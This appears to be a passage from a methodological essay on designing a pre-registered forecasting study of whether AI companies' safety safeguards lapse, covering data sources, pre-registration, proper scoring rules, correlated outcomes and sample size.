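Open Terms Archive's collection on generative AI checks 56 documents that govern the use of AI products, from 12 services, twice a day. Researchers at the University of Bremen use the data in an archive of platform rules. The collection suits questions about what a company lets its customers do, such as whether it still forbids a certain use of its model. The record begins on 11 November 2025, so it can't supply an earlier baseline. It also tracks the English-language versions for the European Union, which may differ from the terms that apply to an American customer. ConductAtlas covers 59 companies and rates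 the importance of each change. It gave a "high" rating to the update that renamed xAI's terms, so its ratings are better used to flag changes for review than to judge their importance.

The Midas Project's Watchtower records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Zhu notes that it logs edits the companies did not announce, but does not report how reliably it codes them. Text changes are easy to verify against an archived copy, but Watchtower's claims that a company has broken a rule are often contested. OpenAI, for example, responded to one by calling its own framework ambiguous. Gallagher points out that no independent body settles such disputes before a model's release. The Midas Project also campaigns on these issues, so a question should use Watchtower to find evidence and name someone else as the judge.

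Zhu's collection gives most framework questions a starting text, with a hash for every file and a public list of corrections. Someone still has to keep downloading new versions, preferably every day and from two places. The EU's AI Office may hold a better record, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to send the office each framework update within five business days, with an account of what changed and why. Forecasters can use that record only if the office publishes it.

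### Safeguards that outsiders cannot see

Some promises can lapse without any public trace. Google's framework commits it to new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied, and later that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations". A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation.

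It is usually better to ask whether a company published an evaluation by the day of a release, because anyone can check that. Asking whether Google had evaluated the February update would have meant relying on Google's word. But a question about publication measures disclosure, and a company may run a test without publishing it, so the wording should not suggest that an unpublished evaluation proves the safeguard is missing.

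Questions about security against theft are even harder to settle, because a company has good reasons not to describe its security. A question could rely on an outside auditor's report, if the company has agreed to publish one. Relying on whistleblowers would bias the results, since staff are more likely to speak up about a broken promise than a kept one.

If the random draw selects a safeguard that nobody can check, the researcher should keep it in the sample and mark it as unresolvable. Replacing it with one that can be checked would hide how many safeguards can't be, and those may well lapse more often because a company can drop them without embarrassment. Suppose 12 of 40 safeguards are unresolvable and seven of the other 28 lapse. The lapse rate among those 28 is 25%, but the rate for all 40 could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the 12 lapsed, to 48%, if all of them did.

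## How are the forecasts registered and scored?

Before anyone can know how the questions will resolve, the researcher posts her full plan to a public registry, which records the date. This pre-registration makes later changes to the study visible. Even with clearly worded questions, she could switch from the strict definition of a lapse to the lenient one once outcomes start to arrive, or decide that a safeguard must have been costly because it lapsed.

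### What to fix in advance

Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) warn in *The preregistration revolution* that people easily mistake "postdiction", explaining data they have already seen, for prediction. In one of their examples, a biomedical researcher predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes, and then decides that the one that improved was the most relevant. The 2024 forecast that AI companies would discard their safety frameworks also let people choose how to read it after seeing the outcome, since it was true on two readings and false on two others.

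For a study of current safeguards, the registered file should contain:

- the numbered list of safeguards, the random draw, and the wording of every question
- the codebook
- the cost and enforcement codes for each safeguard
- every forecaster's probability for every question
- the analysis, including which definition of a lapse gives the headline result and how void questions count
- the stopping date, which for the eight questions above would be 14 February 2029, 45 days after the last deadline

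The cost coders should finish before they see any forecasts, because the forecasts could bias them just as knowing the outcomes would. The stopping date prevents someone who expects every restriction to end from keeping the study open until enough of them have.

Fixing the analysis in advance prevents the researcher from trying several and reporting the best. With two definitions of a lapse, three places to divide low cost from high cost and two rules for void questions, she has 12 possible analyses. If cost had no effect and each analysis had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 46% (1 − 0.95^12). The real chance is lower because the analyses use the same data and their results are correlated, but it is still above 5%.

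This study needs to register both its predictions and its analyses. As Ledgerwood (2018) points out in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, registering a prediction exposes a theory to refutation, while registering an analysis limits false positives.

Pre-registration cannot fix a biased sample or a badly worded question. It also does not stop someone from registering 20 studies and publicising the one that worked, so Nosek and colleagues insist that researchers report every registered result. They note that one popular service lets users keep their completed forms private forever, which makes selective reporting easy.

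### Do researchers follow their plans?

Many papers do not fully follow their registered plans. Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, examined 195 plans that economists and political scientists registered between 2011 and 2016, of which 93 had led to a public paper. Only 61% of those papers reported results for all the main hypotheses in the plan, and 18% tested new hypotheses, usually without identifying them as new. The plans were weakest on how to handle problems such as missing data, which only a quarter covered.

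The closest parallel to a study that codes documents is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier research. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* checked 100 registered meta-analyses, and all departed from their plans. The median number of departures was nine, and the median number of undisclosed departures was eight.

It is unclear how much registration reduces bias. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) compared 193 registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found no sign that registration prevented p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result). *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (2024) also found no benefit from registration alone, but found less p-hacking where researchers had also registered a detailed analysis plan.

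The study should therefore register its analysis code, after testing it on invented outcomes. Someone who disagrees with the researcher should review the plan before it is registered. *Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* found that peer-reviewed plans left researchers less freedom than other plans, although 14 of the 19 resulting articles still contained undeclared departures from the plan.

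Some departures from the plan are unavoidable. For example, two AI companies might merge their frameworks in a way the rules do not cover. The researcher should log what she changed, when, and whether she already knew the outcome. She should also pay someone to compare the final report with the plan, because reviewers may not. Only 39% of the researchers Ofosu and Posner surveyed said a journal reviewer had ever mentioned their plan.

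### Who should forecast?

The most important forecasters are people who have publicly argued that restrictions on useful technologies don't last, such as Barnett and his co-founders, and people who doubt this, such as Grace. Registering a probability commits them to a prediction that events can contradict. Nosek and colleagues recommend such arrangements, in which people with rival theories agree on a design and then predict different results. Both sides should approve the wording of the questions before they forecast.

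Experienced forecasters and language models should answer the same questions as the two camps. If they do better than both camps, neither camp's theory adds much to ordinary forecasting skill.

Forecasters should give their probabilities before they see anyone else's. In its 2026 tournament, the forecasting site Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the competing AI systems to prevent copying. Forecasters should also answer every question, because someone who answers only easy ones, such as whether the EU will repeal its ban on nudification apps, will look more skilled than they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes a way to adjust scores for difficulty when people have answered different questions, but the adjustment is unnecessary if everyone answers all of them.

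For a language model, the researcher must register the version, the prompt, the search tools and the date of the run. Otherwise she could try twenty prompts and keep the forecasts she liked. The prompt can matter a great deal. For example, the standard Metaculus prompt includes the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo", which would tend to lower a model's estimated chance that a safeguard lapses. As with model coders, the models should come from more than one developer.

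### How accurate are people and models?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on ordinary questions about elections, prices or company news. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the institute also says that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

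More recent contests gave similar results. In the spring of 2026 Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of leading AI systems on 99 questions. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy, with a 95% range from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous contest, in 2025, it had scored −20.03. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems then took first, second and fifth place in the site's summer competition, whose questions included whether a US state or EU country would restrict data-centre development.

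High accuracy in forecasting policy decisions can be misleading. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict which AI policy measures pass and whom they affect. In its data, passage is confounded with jurisdiction, so a model could score well by recognising the jurisdiction alone. The paper therefore always reports forecasts of passage beside a baseline that accounts for jurisdiction.

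In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about technology and global risks, and 38 of those questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individuals failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so the study should use each group's median, though there was only weak evidence that even the median beat the rule.

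The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its experts gave 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. Forecasters who underestimate how fast AI improves may also underestimate how soon a company will face the full cost of a conditional promise. Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so a good record on questions ending in 2027 would do little to show whose expectations for 2050 are sound.

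### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of a lapse and *o* is 1 if the safeguard lapsed and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026). A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that Meta will loosen its limit on high-risk models scores 0.09 (0.3²) if Meta does and 0.49 (0.7²) if it does not.

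The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability she gave to what happened. The same forecast scores 0.36 (−ln 0.7) if Meta loosens the limit and 1.20 (−ln 0.3) if it does not. Lower scores are again better.

Both scores reward forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. The table shows the average penalty a forecaster should expect if she believes the chance is 70%. The last column uses the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which is a poor score because it doesn't reward honest forecasts.

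| Probability she reports | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

She does best on average by claiming to be certain under the plain distance, but by reporting the 70% she believes under the other two. Those two scores favor honest reporting whatever her belief. If she believes *q* and reports *p*, her expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her report affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Her expected logarithmic score, −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is also lowest there. Statisticians call such scores proper. A prize for first place alone would spoil the incentive to report honestly, because exaggerated forecasts raise the chance of finishing at the top as well as at the bottom.

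Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on events that forecasters consider nearly impossible. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that the EU will drop its ban on nudification apps, another gives 0.1%, and the EU drops it. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% would get an infinite logarithmic penalty, so the plan should set a permitted range for forecasts in advance, such as 0.1% to 99.9%.

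### The past lapse rate as a baseline

A score means little until the researcher compares it with the score of a simple rule. The natural rule is to give every safeguard the past lapse rate of its reference class. That rate must use the same definition of a lapse as the forecast question and cover the same length of time. For example, state nuclear restrictions have lapsed at a rate of 4.1% a year since 2016, so the rule gives a probability of 8% for a two-year question.

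The researcher has to register the baseline too, because the nuclear record alone offers several rates. Where a prediction market exists, its price is a harder baseline to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench forecasters who had answered enough market questions to be tested. Of these, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of forecasters tested.

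### Testing the claim

Two forecasters might disagree about ten costly safeguards that the law enforces. A believer, who thinks that usefulness outweighs even strong enforcement, gives each safeguard a 60% chance of lapsing by the deadline. A sceptic gives each a 10% chance. In this example, one of the ten safeguards lapses.

If the ten outcomes are independent, this result had a probability of 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹, or 0.16%, under the believer's forecast and 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 38.7%, under the sceptic's. It was therefore about 246 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast. A reader who first thought the believer ten times as likely to be right should now think the sceptic about 25 times as likely to be right.

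The scores contain the same information. This table adds a baseline based on assuming that 30% of comparable past restrictions lapsed over the same length of time.

| Forecast for each safeguard | Average Brier score | Total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Believer, 60% | 0.34 | 8.757 |
| Past lapse rate, 30% | 0.13 | 4.414 |
| Sceptic, 10% | 0.09 | 3.251 |

The believer's total logarithmic score is 5.506 higher than the sceptic's, which means the outcomes favour the sceptic by exp(5.506), or 246 to 1. The sceptic's advantage over the baseline is much smaller, at 3.2 to 1. The result would therefore count heavily against the believer without showing that the sceptic's forecasts improve on the historical record. It is also sensitive to a few outcomes. Three lapses would have favoured the sceptic by only 1.4 to 1, and four would have favoured the believer by 10 to 1.

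### When one law decides all ten

The figure of 246 to 1 depends heavily on the assumption that the safeguards lapse independently of one another. Suppose all ten safeguards are state laws, and Congress may pass an act overriding them. The believer and the sceptic agree that each safeguard has a 90% chance of lapsing if Congress acts and a 5% chance if it does not. But the believer thinks Congress has a 65% chance of acting, while the sceptic thinks it has a 6% chance. Each safeguard still has about a 60% chance of lapsing in the believer's view and a 10% chance in the sceptic's.

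If only one of the ten lapses, Congress almost certainly did not act. The sceptic gave Congress a 94% chance of not acting and the believer gave it 35%, so the data favour the sceptic by only 2.7 to 1. The reader who began at ten to one for the believer should still favour the believer by nearly four to one. An election that decided the fate of all ten would weaken the evidence in the same way. The table shows intermediate cases, with the same probabilities for each overriding act.

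| What decides the ten safeguards | Odds for the sceptic after one lapse |
|---|---|
| Ten separate decisions | 246 to 1 |
| Five acts, each covering two safeguards | about 30 to 1 |
| Two acts, each covering five | about 7 to 1 |
| One act covering all ten | 2.7 to 1 |

Forecasters should therefore register a probability for each shared event, and then the probability that each safeguard lapses if the event happens and if it doesn't. These conditional forecasts may need extra checking when AI systems make them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that specialists still think they are weaker than top superforecasters on such questions.

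### How many questions are enough?

The number of questions needed to tell which forecast is right depends on how far apart the forecasts are. If the sceptic says 10%, the believer says 60%, and the sceptic is right, about nine independent questions will on average produce odds of 100 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. If the two had said 20% and 30%, and 20% were right, they would need about 180 questions.

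Testing whether cost affects how often safeguards lapse also takes a large sample. If the true lapse rates are 40% for costly safeguards and 20% for low-cost ones, the researcher needs about 80 safeguards in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 20 in each group, the chance is less than a third.

Ranking good forecasters is harder still. The 99 questions in the Metaculus contest could not show whether the professionals or the AI systems were more accurate, and *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test in which 64 questions were too few to distinguish an AI system's accuracy from the market's. A study with a few dozen questions can provide strong evidence against an extreme view, but it can't show which of two sensible forecasters is better. Drawing a new sample every year would help, although the same companies and legislatures would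 keep appearing.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If experts say that Anthropic will probably drop its promise to delay, staff and customers may object early enough to save the promise. A forecast that Congress will override a state law could instead persuade companies to stop preparing to comply, which would weaken support for the law. Decision-makers already buy such forecasts. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the forecasting company Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector, and has also worked for the British government.

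The researcher can reduce this problem by sealing the probabilities until the questions resolve, which Nosek and colleagues mention some registries allow. She can also publish only the hash of the file, which later proves that nobody has changed it. The file should include a long random string, because if it held only a single whole-number percentage, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. But while a forecast is sealed, people who rely on the safeguard cannot use it as a warning.

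A compromise is to publish a random half of the forecasts and seal the rest. All the questions would be public, so any difference in lapse rates beyond chance would come from publishing the probabilities. If 20 of 100 safeguards with published forecasts lapsed, against 35 of 100 with sealed ones, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in fifty. The test of the claim should then use only the sealed half, because the published forecasts may have changed the outcomes.
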